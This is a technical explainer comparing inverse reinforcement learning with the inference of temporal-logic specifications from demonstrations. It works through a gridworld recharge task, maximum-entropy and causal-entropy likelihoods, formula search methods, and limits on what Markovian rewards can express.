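# Learning intent from demonstrations: inferring temporal logic specifications compared with inferring reward functions

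## Two ways to write down what a demonstrator wants

In learning from demonstrations, a branch of robotics and machine learning, a program uses recordings of someone carrying out a task to work out how a machine should do it. The simplest programs copy the demonstrator's actions. Others try to recover the demonstrator's goal, so that the machine can plan its own way to reach it in situations the demonstrator never showed. These programs need a notation for goals, and researchers differ on which to use. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) expresses the goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and models the demonstrator as someone who seeks a high total. Specification inference expresses the goal as a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. The formula classifies whole episodes of behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable.

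### The recharge grid

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example that suits both notations. At each step, a robot on a grid of coloured tiles moves north, south, east or west and senses the colour of the tile it lands on. It must reach a yellow tile (a charging station) and must never touch a red one (lava). If it has stepped on a blue tile (water), it must also step on a brown one (for drying off) before it goes to yellow. In the paper's scenario, the robot already has the rules about recharging and lava built in, and a human operator gives five demonstrations to convey the rule about water.

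*Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) later added a downward wind that pushes the robot off its intended path. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) used an 8-by-8 grid on which the wind pushes the robot down with probability 1/32 at each step, whatever move it attempts. The demonstrator in that paper tries to move left, slips into the water, makes a detour over a brown tile and then heads down the grid. An observer who knows only about lava and charging stations will find the detour puzzling, because a more direct way to a charger was open. Both kinds of inference look for a goal that would make such behaviour unsurprising.

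### States, rewards and IRL

Both approaches model the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A and a transition function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The process is called Markov because this probability depends only on the current state and action. In the grid example, the state is the robot's tile, and P includes the effect of the wind. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A demonstration, or trace, is the demonstrator's sequence of states and actions, written s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on.

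Most definitions, such as the one in *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn to follow temporal-logic instructions, add a reward function r(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 five steps ahead is worth 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9. Vazquez-Chanlatte's doctoral thesis, *Specifications from Demonstrations* (2022), interprets discounting by γ as equivalent to a 1 − γ chance that the episode ends at each step. Under either interpretation, the agent has a reason to prefer short routes.

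Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, define inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour, the reverse of deriving behaviour from a reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for MDPs and began by characterising the whole set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. That set is large and includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and so fits any demonstration. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this ambiguity with a model on which much later work builds. The model gives each path a probability that grows exponentially with its reward, and gives paths with equal reward equal probability. It also allows for demonstrators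 who sometimes choose badly. For environments with random outcomes, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends a later variant that conditions each action only on what the agent could have known at the time.

In the classic form of IRL, someone lists features f(s) of a state, and the learner finds weights θ such that r(s) = θ · f(s), rather than picking a reward for each state separately. Ziebart and colleagues used GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and 22 features of roads and turns. The weights they learned were in effect penalties in seconds for each mile of a given type of road and for each kind of turn.

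A reward function for the recharge task might give +10 on yellow and −100 on red. This cannot capture the water rule, because a Markovian reward depends only on the current state, action and next state, and a wet robot and a dry one can stand on the same yellow tile. The usual fix is to add a wet-or-dry flag to the state and give −100 for being on yellow while wet. In their 2017 paper, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues gave an IRL learner the features red, yellow and "is wet". A weighted sum of these features cannot penalize only wet recharging, because a penalty on wetness applies to every wet step. Adding a fourth feature for being on yellow while wet would solve this.

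The sizes of the rewards and penalties matter too. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the penalty for lava is only 1. Reaching the charger in three steps, with lava on the second, is then worth about 6.5, while a nine-step route that avoids lava is worth about 3.9. The person or algorithm that sets the penalty has to make it large enough that the longer route is worth more.

### Propositions and temporal operators

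Temporal logic formulas describe states through atomic propositions, which are basic statements that are true or false at each moment. On the grid, these are the four colours. A labelling function L maps each state to the set of propositions that hold in it, so L(s) = {blue} for a water tile. Here the robot's colour sensor serves as L. Applying L to each position in a trace produces a trace of labels, and the truth of a formula depends only on those labels.

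The best-known language for such formulas is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. It adds operators for time to the "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) of ordinary propositional logic. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) uses the four standard operators, which refer to the future, while Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use three that refer to the past.

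| Operator | Meaning | Example on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| G a, "always" | a holds now and at every later step | G ¬red: the robot never touches lava |
| F a, "eventually" | a holds now or at some later step | F yellow: the robot recharges sooner or later |
| X a, "next" | a holds at the next step | X brown: the next tile is a drying tile |
| a U b, "until" | b holds at some point, and a holds until then | ¬yellow U brown: no recharging before a drying tile |
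| H a, "historically" | a has held at every step so far | H ¬red: no lava so far |
| P a, "once" | a has held at some step so far | P blue: the robot has been in water |
| a S b, "since" | a has held at every step after b last held | ¬blue S brown: no water since the last drying tile |

A specification is a yes-or-no property of a whole trace, or, what comes to the same thing, the set of traces that have the property. Read at the end of a trace, the recharge task is:

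(H ¬red ∧ P yellow) ∧ H((yellow ∧ P blue) → (¬blue S brown))

The first bracket covers lava and recharging. The rest requires that, at every step so far, if the robot is on yellow and has ever been in water, it has not been in water since it last visited brown. A trace that runs blue, brown, yellow passes. One that runs blue, yellow fails, and so does one that runs blue, brown, blue, yellow, because the robot got wet again after drying. The formula has no numbers to set, and a trace that crosses lava fails however quickly it reaches the charger.

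Small choices in how a formula is written can matter. For example, one might write the water rule in the future tense, as G(blue → (¬yellow U brown)). This version is stricter because "until" requires the robot to eventually reach a brown tile. A robot that recharges first, then enters water and stops there breaks the future-tense rule but not the past-tense one.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues connect the two notations by treating a specification as a reward, worth 1 for a trace that satisfies it and 0 for any other. This reward depends on the whole trace, so in general it is not Markovian, and standard planning methods for MDPs cannot use it directly.

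### From formula to automaton to product MDP

What is missing is memory, and a finite automaton supplies it. An automaton is a small machine with a fixed number of states that reads the labels of a trace one at a time and changes state according to a table. If the run stops at the first recharge, four states are enough for the recharge task:

| Automaton state | Blue tile | Brown tile | Yellow tile | Red tile |
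|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (start) | Wet | Dry | Done | Failed |
| Wet | Wet | Dry | Failed | Failed |
| Done | Done | Done | Done | Done |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

An uncoloured tile leaves the automaton's state unchanged. A trace satisfies the task if the automaton finishes in "done". The state records only the history that bears on the rule, so it shows that the robot is wet but not where or when it got wet.

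Rules in this form are also easy to combine. In the thesis, Vazquez-Chanlatte draws the grid task as two automata and defines the whole task as their conjunction, so a trace must satisfy both.

Standard LTL describes infinite traces, which have no final state to check. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore translate each formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, whose acceptance condition is a list of pairs of state sets. The automaton accepts a trace if, for at least one pair, the run visits the first set only finitely often and the second infinitely often. For example, with G ¬red, touching lava sends the automaton into a state it can never leave, so an accepted run must never enter that state.

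The product MDP combines the environment with the automaton. Its states are pairs (s, q), where s is an environment state and q is an automaton state. If δ is the automaton's transition table, then action a leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with probability P(s, a, s′) when q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and with probability 0 otherwise. On the 8-by-8 grid with the four-state automaton, there are 64 × 4 = 256 pairs. Suppose the robot, still dry, tries to move left along the edge of the water. With probability 1/32, the wind carries it down onto a blue tile, and the pair changes from (edge tile, dry) to (water tile, wet). If the robot then steps onto yellow before visiting brown, the automaton moves to "failed".

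In this enlarged world the goal is Markovian again, with a reward of 1 for entering "done" and 0 for everything else. A planner can then use familiar methods to maximise the probability of satisfying the formula. This assumes that somebody already has the formula. An engineer who adds a "wet" flag by hand has already guessed most of the water rule. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia point out that an IRL learner starts without the reward, so it has no way to determine beforehand which piece of history to add.

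### Where the rivalry began

The dispute over the two notations started as one about ethics. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark had suggested inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as a route to value alignment, which means making AI systems act in accordance with human values. *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) argued that IRL alone was inadequate, in part because people cannot easily inspect or correct what it learns and because a reward function over ordinary states cannot represent norms about the order of events. The paper proposed a hybrid in which explicit norms in logic limit what a reward-seeking agent may do, and suggested that a machine could learn those norms from behaviour by inferring automata.

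Two of the three, Kasenberg and Scheutz, then worked on the learning problem themselves, citing the critique as their motive. Their method searches for LTL formulas that the demonstrator violates less than an agent acting at random would, and it prefers short formulas. They tried it in two simple domains. In the same year, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and their co-authors, at Berkeley and SRI International, took the opposite attitude to IRL and adapted its maximum-entropy form to specifications. They presented that work in 2018 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

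A third group, mostly at MIT, also published a first version of its method in 2018, then extended it in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019). The method is limited to formulas built from templates for conditions that must always hold (such as staying out of a no-fly zone), subtasks that the demonstrator must eventually complete, and orderings among the subtasks. It returns a probability distribution over formulas rather than a single formula. The group tested it on a synthetic task, on setting a dinner table and on simulated missions with several aircraft.

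Earlier methods inferred temporal rules from data, especially software logs, and usually looked for rules that the recorded runs obey. A demonstration also comes with a model of what the demonstrator could have done and how chance could affect the outcome. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia give the example of a robot on the windy grid whose recorded path fails at its task. One can still infer from its attempted moves that it meant to reach yellow and avoid red.

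Specification inference and reward inference share many methods. Vazquez-Chanlatte observes that specification inference has developed much as reward inference did before it, with versions based on optimal control, Bayesian inference and maximum entropy. Work on specification inference continues in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (July 2026) and *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (November 2026).

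### Misspecification

Misspecification is a mismatch between what the learner assumes or infers and what the demonstrator wants or does. Changing the notation does not eliminate it. Vazquez-Chanlatte, who argues for specifications throughout the thesis, concedes that specifying the wrong behaviour "is still possible - if not inevitable", and that the claimed advantages of formulas depend on a shared vocabulary.

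The error can come from the form of the goal, as when a reward that depends only on the tile has to represent the water rule. It can also come from the vocabulary, since a robot that cannot tell brown tiles from plain ones cannot express "dry off first" in either weights or logic. A faulty model of the demonstrator can cause errors too, for example when a learner that ignores the wind mistakes a slip into the water for a choice. Finally, the demonstrations themselves may be bad. Arnold and colleagues imagine a shop where the chance of being caught is so low that a reward-seeking agent does best by stealing, and an IRL learner that takes this agent as its demonstrator will learn to steal as well.

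## How each method gets from demonstrations to a goal

Maximum-entropy IRL and the best-known method of specification inference share most of their mathematics. Both compute how probable each possible trace would be if the demonstrator had a given goal, and search for the goal that makes the recorded traces most probable. They differ in the form of the goal, which affects both the result and how a program has to search for the goal.

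A simplified version of the lava problem can serve as input to both methods. There is no wind, and the robot makes two left-or-right choices, which give it four routes of equal length to the charger. Two routes avoid lava, one crosses one red tile, and one crosses two. In ten demonstrations, the demonstrator takes a lava-free route nine times and the route with one red tile once. A robot that chose at random would take each route a quarter of the time.

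### Fitting a reward

The IRL learner first reduces each trace ξ to its feature count f(ξ), the sum of f(s) over the trace's states, so the trace's total reward is θ · f(ξ). Here the only feature is "red", and its average count over the ten demonstrations is 0.1.

Many probability distributions over the four routes have an average red count of 0.1. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the counts allow and so adds no further preferences. It has the form

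P(ξ | θ) = w(ξ) · exp(θ · f(ξ)) / Z(θ)

The dynamics weight w(ξ) is the product of the transition probabilities P(s, a, s′) along the trace, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to 1. For every possible route, w is 1 when there is no wind. With wind, the formula is an approximation based on the assumption that randomness in the environment has little effect on behaviour.

The learner then adjusts θ to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. The slope of the average log-likelihood is the average feature count in the demonstrations minus the model's average. At θ = 0, the model's average is 0.75 red tiles per route, against 0.1 in the demonstrations, so the slope is −0.65 and the learner lowers θ. The two averages match at θ ≈ −1.80, where each red tile divides a route's probability by about six. The learner outputs this weight, which is a penalty of 1.8 units of reward per red tile.

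The number of routes grows exponentially with their length, so a program cannot list them all in larger environments. Ziebart and colleagues instead compute the expected counts in two sweeps. The backward sweep starts at the end of the episode and adds up the exponentiated rewards of all the routes onward from each state and action. These sums determine the probability of each action. The forward sweep begins at the start state and uses these probabilities to calculate the expected number of visits to each state.

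They tested the method on the Pittsburgh road network, with more than 300,000 road segments as states, and sped it up by considering only a fixed class of reasonably good paths. On held-out trips, the model's most likely route covered 78.8% of the distance the taxi driver actually drove, compared with 77.7% for the best rival IRL model and 72.4% for a prediction of the fastest route. The gain over other IRL models was small, but the experiment showed that the fitting procedure worked on a city-sized road network.

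If all ten demonstrations had avoided lava, the observed count would be zero. No finite penalty can match that exactly, so the fit would push θ towards minus infinity. In practice, the learner needs some limit on the size of the weights, and the optimiser that Ziebart and colleagues used has this effect.

### The same principle with a yes-or-no goal

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues apply the maximum-entropy principle to a single feature, the 0-or-1 reward φ(ξ) for satisfying a formula φ. The likelihood becomes w(ξ) · exp(λφ(ξ)) / Z, with one weight λ in place of θ. Two quantities determine the rest: the rate p at which the demonstrator satisfies φ, and the chance satisfaction rate q, which is the probability that random actions would satisfy φ.

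Since φ has only two values, the exponential factor has only two values as well, and λ drops out of the calculation. All the satisfying traces share one factor and all the violating traces share the other, so within each group the traces keep the proportions they would have under random actions. Random actions give the satisfying group a total probability of q, and the demonstrator gives it p. Every satisfying trace therefore becomes p/q times as probable as it would be by chance, and every violating trace (1 − p)/(1 − q) times as probable:

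P(ξ | φ) = P_random(ξ) · p/q if ξ satisfies φ

P(ξ | φ) = P_random(ξ) · (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it does not

For the rule H ¬red on the four routes, p is 0.9 and q is 0.5. The factors are 1.8 and 0.2, which can be set beside the fitted reward:

| Route | Demonstrations | Probability by chance | Probability under fitted reward | Probability under fitted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the two lava-free routes | 9 between them | 0.25 | 0.456 | 0.45 |
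| One red tile | 1 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.05 |
| Two red tiles | 0 | 0.25 | 0.012 | 0.05 |

The two models nearly agree about the lava-free routes but differ on those that cross red tiles. Under the reward, a route that crosses two red tiles is about a sixth as likely as a route that crosses one, while the rule puts both in the same class of failures.

To compare formulas, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues take the logarithm of the likelihood of the whole set of demonstrations X. The term for random behaviour is the same for every formula, so they can ignore it. If they also estimate p as the share of demonstrations that satisfy φ, what remains is

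score(φ) = |X| · [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two biased coins with probabilities p and q of landing heads. It measures how poorly random behaviour would explain the demonstrator's record on this rule. For H ¬red it is 0.37, so the ten demonstrations give a score of 3.7. A formula and its negation have the same divergence, so the method chooses between them by assuming that the demonstrator does at least as well as chance.

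### Strict rules and lucky passes

Suppose ten demonstrations all satisfy two formulas, one with a chance rate of 0.5 and the other with a chance rate of 0.05. Since p = 1, the divergence is −ln q, which is 0.69 for the first formula and 3.00 for the second. Over ten demonstrations, the scores are 6.9 and 30.0. The difference is about 23 in log-odds, so the evidence favours the stricter formula by ten billion to one.

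This is because the first record is more likely to be luck. A robot moving at random would pass the easy rule ten times in a row about once in a thousand attempts, but the strict rule only about once in ten trillion. A formula that every possible trace satisfies has q = 1 and scores zero, even if the demonstrator always obeys it. A rule scores well only if the demonstrator usually obeys it and it is hard to obey by accident.

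If one of the ten demonstrations breaks the strict rule, p falls to 0.9 and the score per demonstration becomes

0.9 ln(0.9/0.05) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.95) = 2.601 − 0.225 ≈ 2.38

The total drops from 30.0 to 23.8, still far above the easy rule's 6.9. Tolerating violations is useful on a windy grid, where a demonstrator with the right goal can still fail. With five violations in ten demonstrations, the strict rule scores 0.83 per demonstration and still beats an easy rule that the demonstrator never broke. It falls behind only at the sixth violation, when its score drops to 0.56.

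The score doesn't penalize a rule for being too strict. Every demonstration satisfies the specification "produce one of these ten recorded traces", and random behavior would almost never satisfy it, so it would score higher than any sensible description of the task. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues treat all candidate formulas as equally likely beforehand, so only their choice of candidates excludes such rules. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia later described good prior probabilities as essential for avoiding overfitting, but they too left the problem largely unsolved.

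### The search through 930 formulas

For each candidate formula, the program can easily find p by checking each demonstration against the formula. Finding q requires adding up the probabilities of all the random traces that satisfy the formula, a counting problem that is hard in the worst case. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore designed their search to compute q as seldom as possible.

The program avoids some computation because some formulas imply others. If φ₁ implies φ₂, random actions satisfy φ₁ no more often than φ₂. If the same demonstrations satisfy both, φ₁ must score at least as well, so the program need not compute q for φ₂. The program arranges the candidates in a graph, with "false" at one end, "true" at the other and stricter formulas before the looser ones they imply. It starts from "false" and computes q for a formula only when more demonstrations satisfy it than satisfy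 any of its immediate stricter neighbours.

In the experiment on the recharge grid, the candidates for the missing rule about drying off came from a small grammar that combines the four colours with a few logical and temporal operators. After the researchers removed formulas that were trivially false, 930 remained, including odd ones such as a rule that the robot should be wet before it enters lava. From five demonstrations, the program picked

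H((yellow ∧ P blue) → (¬blue S brown))

which is exactly the drying rule. The run took about 95 seconds and needed 172 chance-rate queries, at an average of 0.4 seconds each. A brute-force search would have needed more than five times as many.

The score ranked the correct formula above several hundred others using very little data. The conditions were favourable, though, because the candidates included the correct formula, the robot already had a description of the rest of the task, and there was only one grid.

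### Separating luck from intention

Both likelihoods so far have a flaw when the environment is random. They raise the probability of a whole trace according to how good it is, including the parts determined by chance. Suppose an agent has only one available action, which succeeds 1% of the time and brings a reward of 5 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The formula weights success by 0.01 × e⁵, or about 1.48, and failure by 0.99. It therefore gives success a probability of 60% instead of 1%, as though the agent could control the outcome.

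*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, lists this among the main theoretical drawbacks of maximum-entropy IRL. The remedy is maximum causal entropy, in which each choice may depend on the past but not on future luck. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia brought it to specifications in 2019. Their model works backwards from the end of the episode, where a trace ξ has value V(ξ) = λ if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not. At earlier steps,

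Q(ξ, a) = the average of V over the possible outcomes of action a

V(ξ) = ln Σₐ exp Q(ξ, a)

and the agent takes action a with probability exp(Q(ξ, a) − V(ξ)). Because the model takes a plain average over the wind's outcomes, it cannot make a lucky gust more likely. The program adjusts λ by repeated bisection until the agent succeeds at the required rate.

With this correction, the method can no longer use its simple formula in p and q. The program now has to plan for each candidate, and the value of a position can depend on everything that happened before it. With four moves and two possible wind outcomes per step, the tree of possible ten-step episodes has 8¹⁰ branches, or about a billion. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia avoid building this tree by merging branches with identical futures into a binary decision diagram, a compressed representation whose size grows at most linearly with the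 length of the episode. For the full recharge task, the diagram had 577 nodes and took 1.6 seconds to build.

They tested the model on six demonstrations, including one that failed because the robot kept slipping and ran out of time to dry off. The true specification had a log-likelihood 27 above that of random behaviour, compared with 15 above for the next best, which left out the lava rule. In the failed run on the windy grid, the robot tried to reach yellow and avoid red. Given only that demonstration, the earlier model ranked the true task below each of its two halves, and ranked all three below random behaviour. The causal model gave the true task more than three times the relative likelihood of any alternative.

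Causal entropy has since become common in reward learning too. In 2022, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* called it the most popular formulation of IRL. But the original version is still in use. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) teaches it, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out the same likelihood and feature-matching gradient.

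### Violation cost and genetic search

Kasenberg and Scheutz also compare the demonstrator with an agent that acts at random, but they measure how badly a trace breaks a rule, whereas the KL score counts only whether it does. Their violation cost is the smallest discounted number of time steps one would have to delete from the trace to make the rest satisfy the formula. With a discount factor of 0.9, a trace that touches lava only at step 3 has a violation cost of 0.9³, or 0.73, under G ¬red. If it touches lava at steps 3 and 4, the violation cost is 1.39.

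The search has two objectives: a violation cost far below that of random behaviour, and a formula with few symbols. The method sets no fixed trade-off between them and returns the Pareto-efficient formulas, those for which the search found no alternative at least as good on both objectives and better on one.

The search uses genetic programming. Each formula is a tree of operators and propositions, and the program repeatedly swaps branches between good formulas or changes them at random. Kasenberg and Scheutz did 20 runs per setting, each with a population of 100 formulas over 50 generations. They considered only formulas of the form G φ.

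Their first test had two states, good and bad, and an action that reached the good one only 1% of the time. The demonstrator kept trying to be in the good state, as the rule G good requires, but nearly always failed. As on the windy grid, the demonstrator's actions were therefore better evidence of the goal than the states that resulted. When the method used only the states that occurred, 18 of 20 runs settled on a formula that nothing can satisfy. When it also used the demonstrator's choice of actions, all 20 runs recovered G good.

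The second test used a cleaning robot with 77 states, five actions and a battery to recharge. The intended formula was G((X vacuum) U roomClean), which roughly means "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". The search generated this formula, but it was not among the Pareto-efficient results because G(F roomClean), "the room is always eventually clean", was shorter and fit the demonstrations slightly better. Kasenberg and Scheutz say the simpler formulas arguably describe the behaviour better, since they lead to identical trajectories.

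Run times were long for such small problems. The cleaning task took about 5 hours 19 minutes with the state-based objective and 9 hours 9 minutes with the action-based one. For each candidate formula, the program has to build an automaton and a product MDP, then compute violation costs over the product MDP's larger set of states. Kasenberg and Scheutz called the approach intractable for much larger problems and conceded that IRL would probably converge faster in both of their tests, where a simple reward on states would be enough.

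### What each method needs beforehand

The methods described so far all need a model of the environment, at least to work out what random behaviour would look like. Shah and colleagues' method does not. Their formulas are lists of clauses joined by "and", and each demonstration that satisfies a formula with N clauses contributes a factor of 2ᴺ to its likelihood. This amounts to the KL score when every demonstration satisfies the formula and random behaviour is assumed to satisfy each clause half the time, so that q = 2⁻ᴺ. The assumption avoids a lot of calculation, but it means that a clause that is almost impossible to violate raises the likelihood as much as one that is very hard to satisfy.

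| | Maximum-entropy IRL | KL score | Violation cost | Clause counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Transition probabilities | Transition probabilities or a simulator, to find the chance rate | Transition probabilities | No model |
| Vocabulary | Features of states | Propositions and a pool of candidate formulas | Propositions and the LTL operators | Propositions, possible subtasks and templates |
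| Demonstrator | Takes a path with probability exponential in its reward | Satisfies the formula at some rate and is otherwise random | Violates the formula less than a random agent | Would satisfy each clause half the time by chance |
| Procedure | Gradient ascent | Search ordered by implication | Genetic programming | Random sampling of formulas |
| Output | A weight for each feature | One formula | Several formulas that trade fit against length | A probability for each formula |

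Shah and colleagues' program draws 10,000 sample formulas using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that draws more probable formulas more often. In two simulated navigation tasks, this took 10 minutes with five demonstrations and 90 minutes with fifty.

In their table-setting experiment, the most probable formula inferred from 71 demonstrations, with one choice of prior, required people to put down the fork before the spoon. The task had no such rule, but people had followed that order in all but four demonstrations. A model of the environment would not have prevented this error. Random placement puts the fork first only about half the time, so the KL score would have credited the rule too. Neither method can distinguish a habit from an intention when both produce the same pattern.

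The formula-based methods also assume that the recorded labels are correct, for example that the robot was on a brown tile when its sensor reported one. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* addresses the case where the content of the traces is uncertain.

### Fitting by gradient and searching for formulas

A reward learner can improve its answer gradually, because the gradient gives the direction in which to adjust each feature's weight. If the model's predicted paths cross lava more often than the demonstrations do, the gradient lowers the weight on lava. In deterministic environments the problem is convex, so the learner cannot get stuck at a poor local optimum. Each step requires the two sweeps through the environment, which can be slow. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural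 network. The problem is then no longer convex, but the learner can still follow the gradient.

Formulas have no such gradient, because a program cannot change "eventually" into "until" by a small amount, and changing a single symbol can alter which traces pass. Part of a good specification can also score worse than no specification. In Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia's experiment with six demonstrations, "avoid lava" on its own had a log-likelihood 22 below that of random behaviour, although it was part of the best specification. A search that started from that clause could easily discard it.

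The number of possible formulas also grows exponentially with their length. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025), a survey of ways to learn LTL formulas, describes a parallel search on graphics processors as perhaps the most scalable method. In *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover*, Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues (2025) found that even this kind of enumeration could not go much beyond size 8, counting each operator and proposition as 1. By that count, the drying rule has size 10. The search through 930 formulas could reach it only because the researchers had designed a grammar that excluded nearly all others.

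Bathie and colleagues' program, Bolt, looks for a short formula that separates traces someone has already labelled as good from those labelled as bad. It enumerates small formulas and then joins them with "and" and "or" until the combination fits. It was more than 100 times faster than the previous best tools on over 70% of the benchmark problems, and its formulas were at least as short in 98% of cases. Demonstrations, however, come without such labels. Usually nobody has recorded any bad traces, and a demonstration spoiled by wind may look like a bad trace.

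In 2021, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues introduced Demonstration Informed Specification Search (DISS), which turns demonstrations into labelled examples. The program proposes an automaton and uses a causal-entropy planner to calculate how surprising the demonstrations would be if that automaton were the goal. It then uses a gradient to choose another path and assigns it a tentative label that would make the demonstrations less surprising. For example, to account for the detour over the brown tile on the windy grid, it marks the direct route to the charger as a bad example. A separate solver then looks for small automata that fit the labels so far.

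When DISS already had the rules about lava and recharging, it needed fewer than six rounds to find a probable automaton from one unfinished demonstration. The full run took 353 seconds, compared with 820 for a search that tried automata in order of size. When the whole task had to be learned from two demonstrations, DISS took 542 seconds and the search took 617. In both cases DISS learned the rule about drying off before recharging, but its automata differed from the true one in places where the grid provided almost no evidence.

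Because DISS treats the solver as a replaceable part, *L*LM* (2024) could combine it with a language model that answers questions about a description of the task. The demonstrations can then settle ambiguities in the description. Language can also replace demonstrations altogether. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes learning from examples and direct input as the two main ways to design a specification, and direct input now includes translation from ordinary language by large language models.

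*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) returns to genetic search but assumes that the task's reward is known and only a temporal constraint is missing. The program trains a policy to maximise the reward, then searches for a formula that every demonstration satisfies and that as many of the policy's traces as possible violate. It retrains the policy under that formula and repeats the process. A formula therefore scores well only if agents pursuing the reward would otherwise violate it, which is a harder test than comparison with random behaviour. The search needs no templates, and a penalty on large trees keeps the formulas short. However, it is much more sensitive to mistakes in the demonstrations than the KL score is, because a single demonstration that violates a formula reduces that formula's fitness to zero.

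## Tasks that depend on what happened earlier

In the lava example, a reward and a rule described the demonstrator in nearly the same way, because touching lava is bad whatever the robot did before. But under the water rule, whether the robot may stop on a yellow tile depends on where it has been. Critics of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) have used such tasks to argue that it is unfit for learning norms.

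### One state, two correct actions

Arnold and colleagues supported the argument with a proof that needs only three states. Picture them in a line, as west, middle and east. From either end, the only action leads to the middle. In the middle, the agent chooses between going west and going east. It has to obey two norms:

- After being in the west, it must pass through the middle and go on to the east.
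- After being in the east, it must pass through the middle and must not go back to the east.

An obedient agent that starts in the west therefore goes to the middle, then east, back to the middle, then west, and so on. It must alternate between going east and going west from the middle, although the state there is the same each time.

A Markovian reward cannot require this. The value of each choice is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to:

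Q(middle, go east) = r(middle, go east) + γV(east)

Q(middle, go west) = r(middle, go west) + γV(west)

Neither line depends on how the agent reached the middle, so if one value is larger, it is larger on every visit. This is an instance of the theorem that, for any Markovian reward, some optimal policy assigns one fixed action to each state. A reward can make alternation optimal only if the two values are equal, and then every other policy in this environment is optimal too, as it is when the reward is zero everywhere.

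An agent that always makes the same choice breaks the norms more than half the time, although Arnold and colleagues conclude that it does so exactly half the time. Half is the rate at which a fixed choice disagrees with the demonstrator's choices, but the agent's choice also affects where it goes next. If it always goes east, it shuttles between the middle and the east, and every visit to the middle after the first ends in a violation. If it always goes west, it never reaches the east and is wrong every time. Choosing at random helps somewhat. A choice is correct only if it differs from the one before, so an agent that goes east with probability x is wrong on a share x² + (1 − x)² of visits. This share is lowest at x = 0.5, where it equals one half.

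If the state also includes one bit recording which end the agent visited last, a reward of 1 for heading to the opposite end makes alternation the only optimal behaviour.

### What Markovian rewards can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered tasks defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each definition, they proved that there are environments and tasks for which no Markovian reward works. A temporal logic specification amounts to a ranking of trajectories that places those that satisfy the formula above those that violate it.

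Their examples of acceptable policies do not involve memory, since each policy assigns one action to each state. One example is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is just the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, and no Markovian reward places all four above every other policy. The reason is easier to see with two states and two actions, where the agent must choose a different action in each state. If a reward makes both of the policies that do this optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so the policies that repeat an action are optimal too.

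In IRL, a reward that ignores earlier moves becomes a problem when demonstrators achieve the same goal in different ways. Suppose one demonstrator crosses a grid by always going north and another by always going east, and the learner sees both from every starting tile. A reward that makes both demonstrators optimal has to value north and east equally on each tile, so a zigzag is also optimal. The temporal logic formula (G north) ∨ (G east), which means "always go north or always go east", excludes the zigzag.

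Abel and colleagues also found an efficient way to test whether a suitable reward exists. Their algorithm compares the acceptable policies with all those that differ from one of them by a single action, and uses linear programming to look for a reward that separates the two groups. They tried it in small random environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some tasks had no suitable reward. The share of such tasks was higher when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments even if no single reward works in both.

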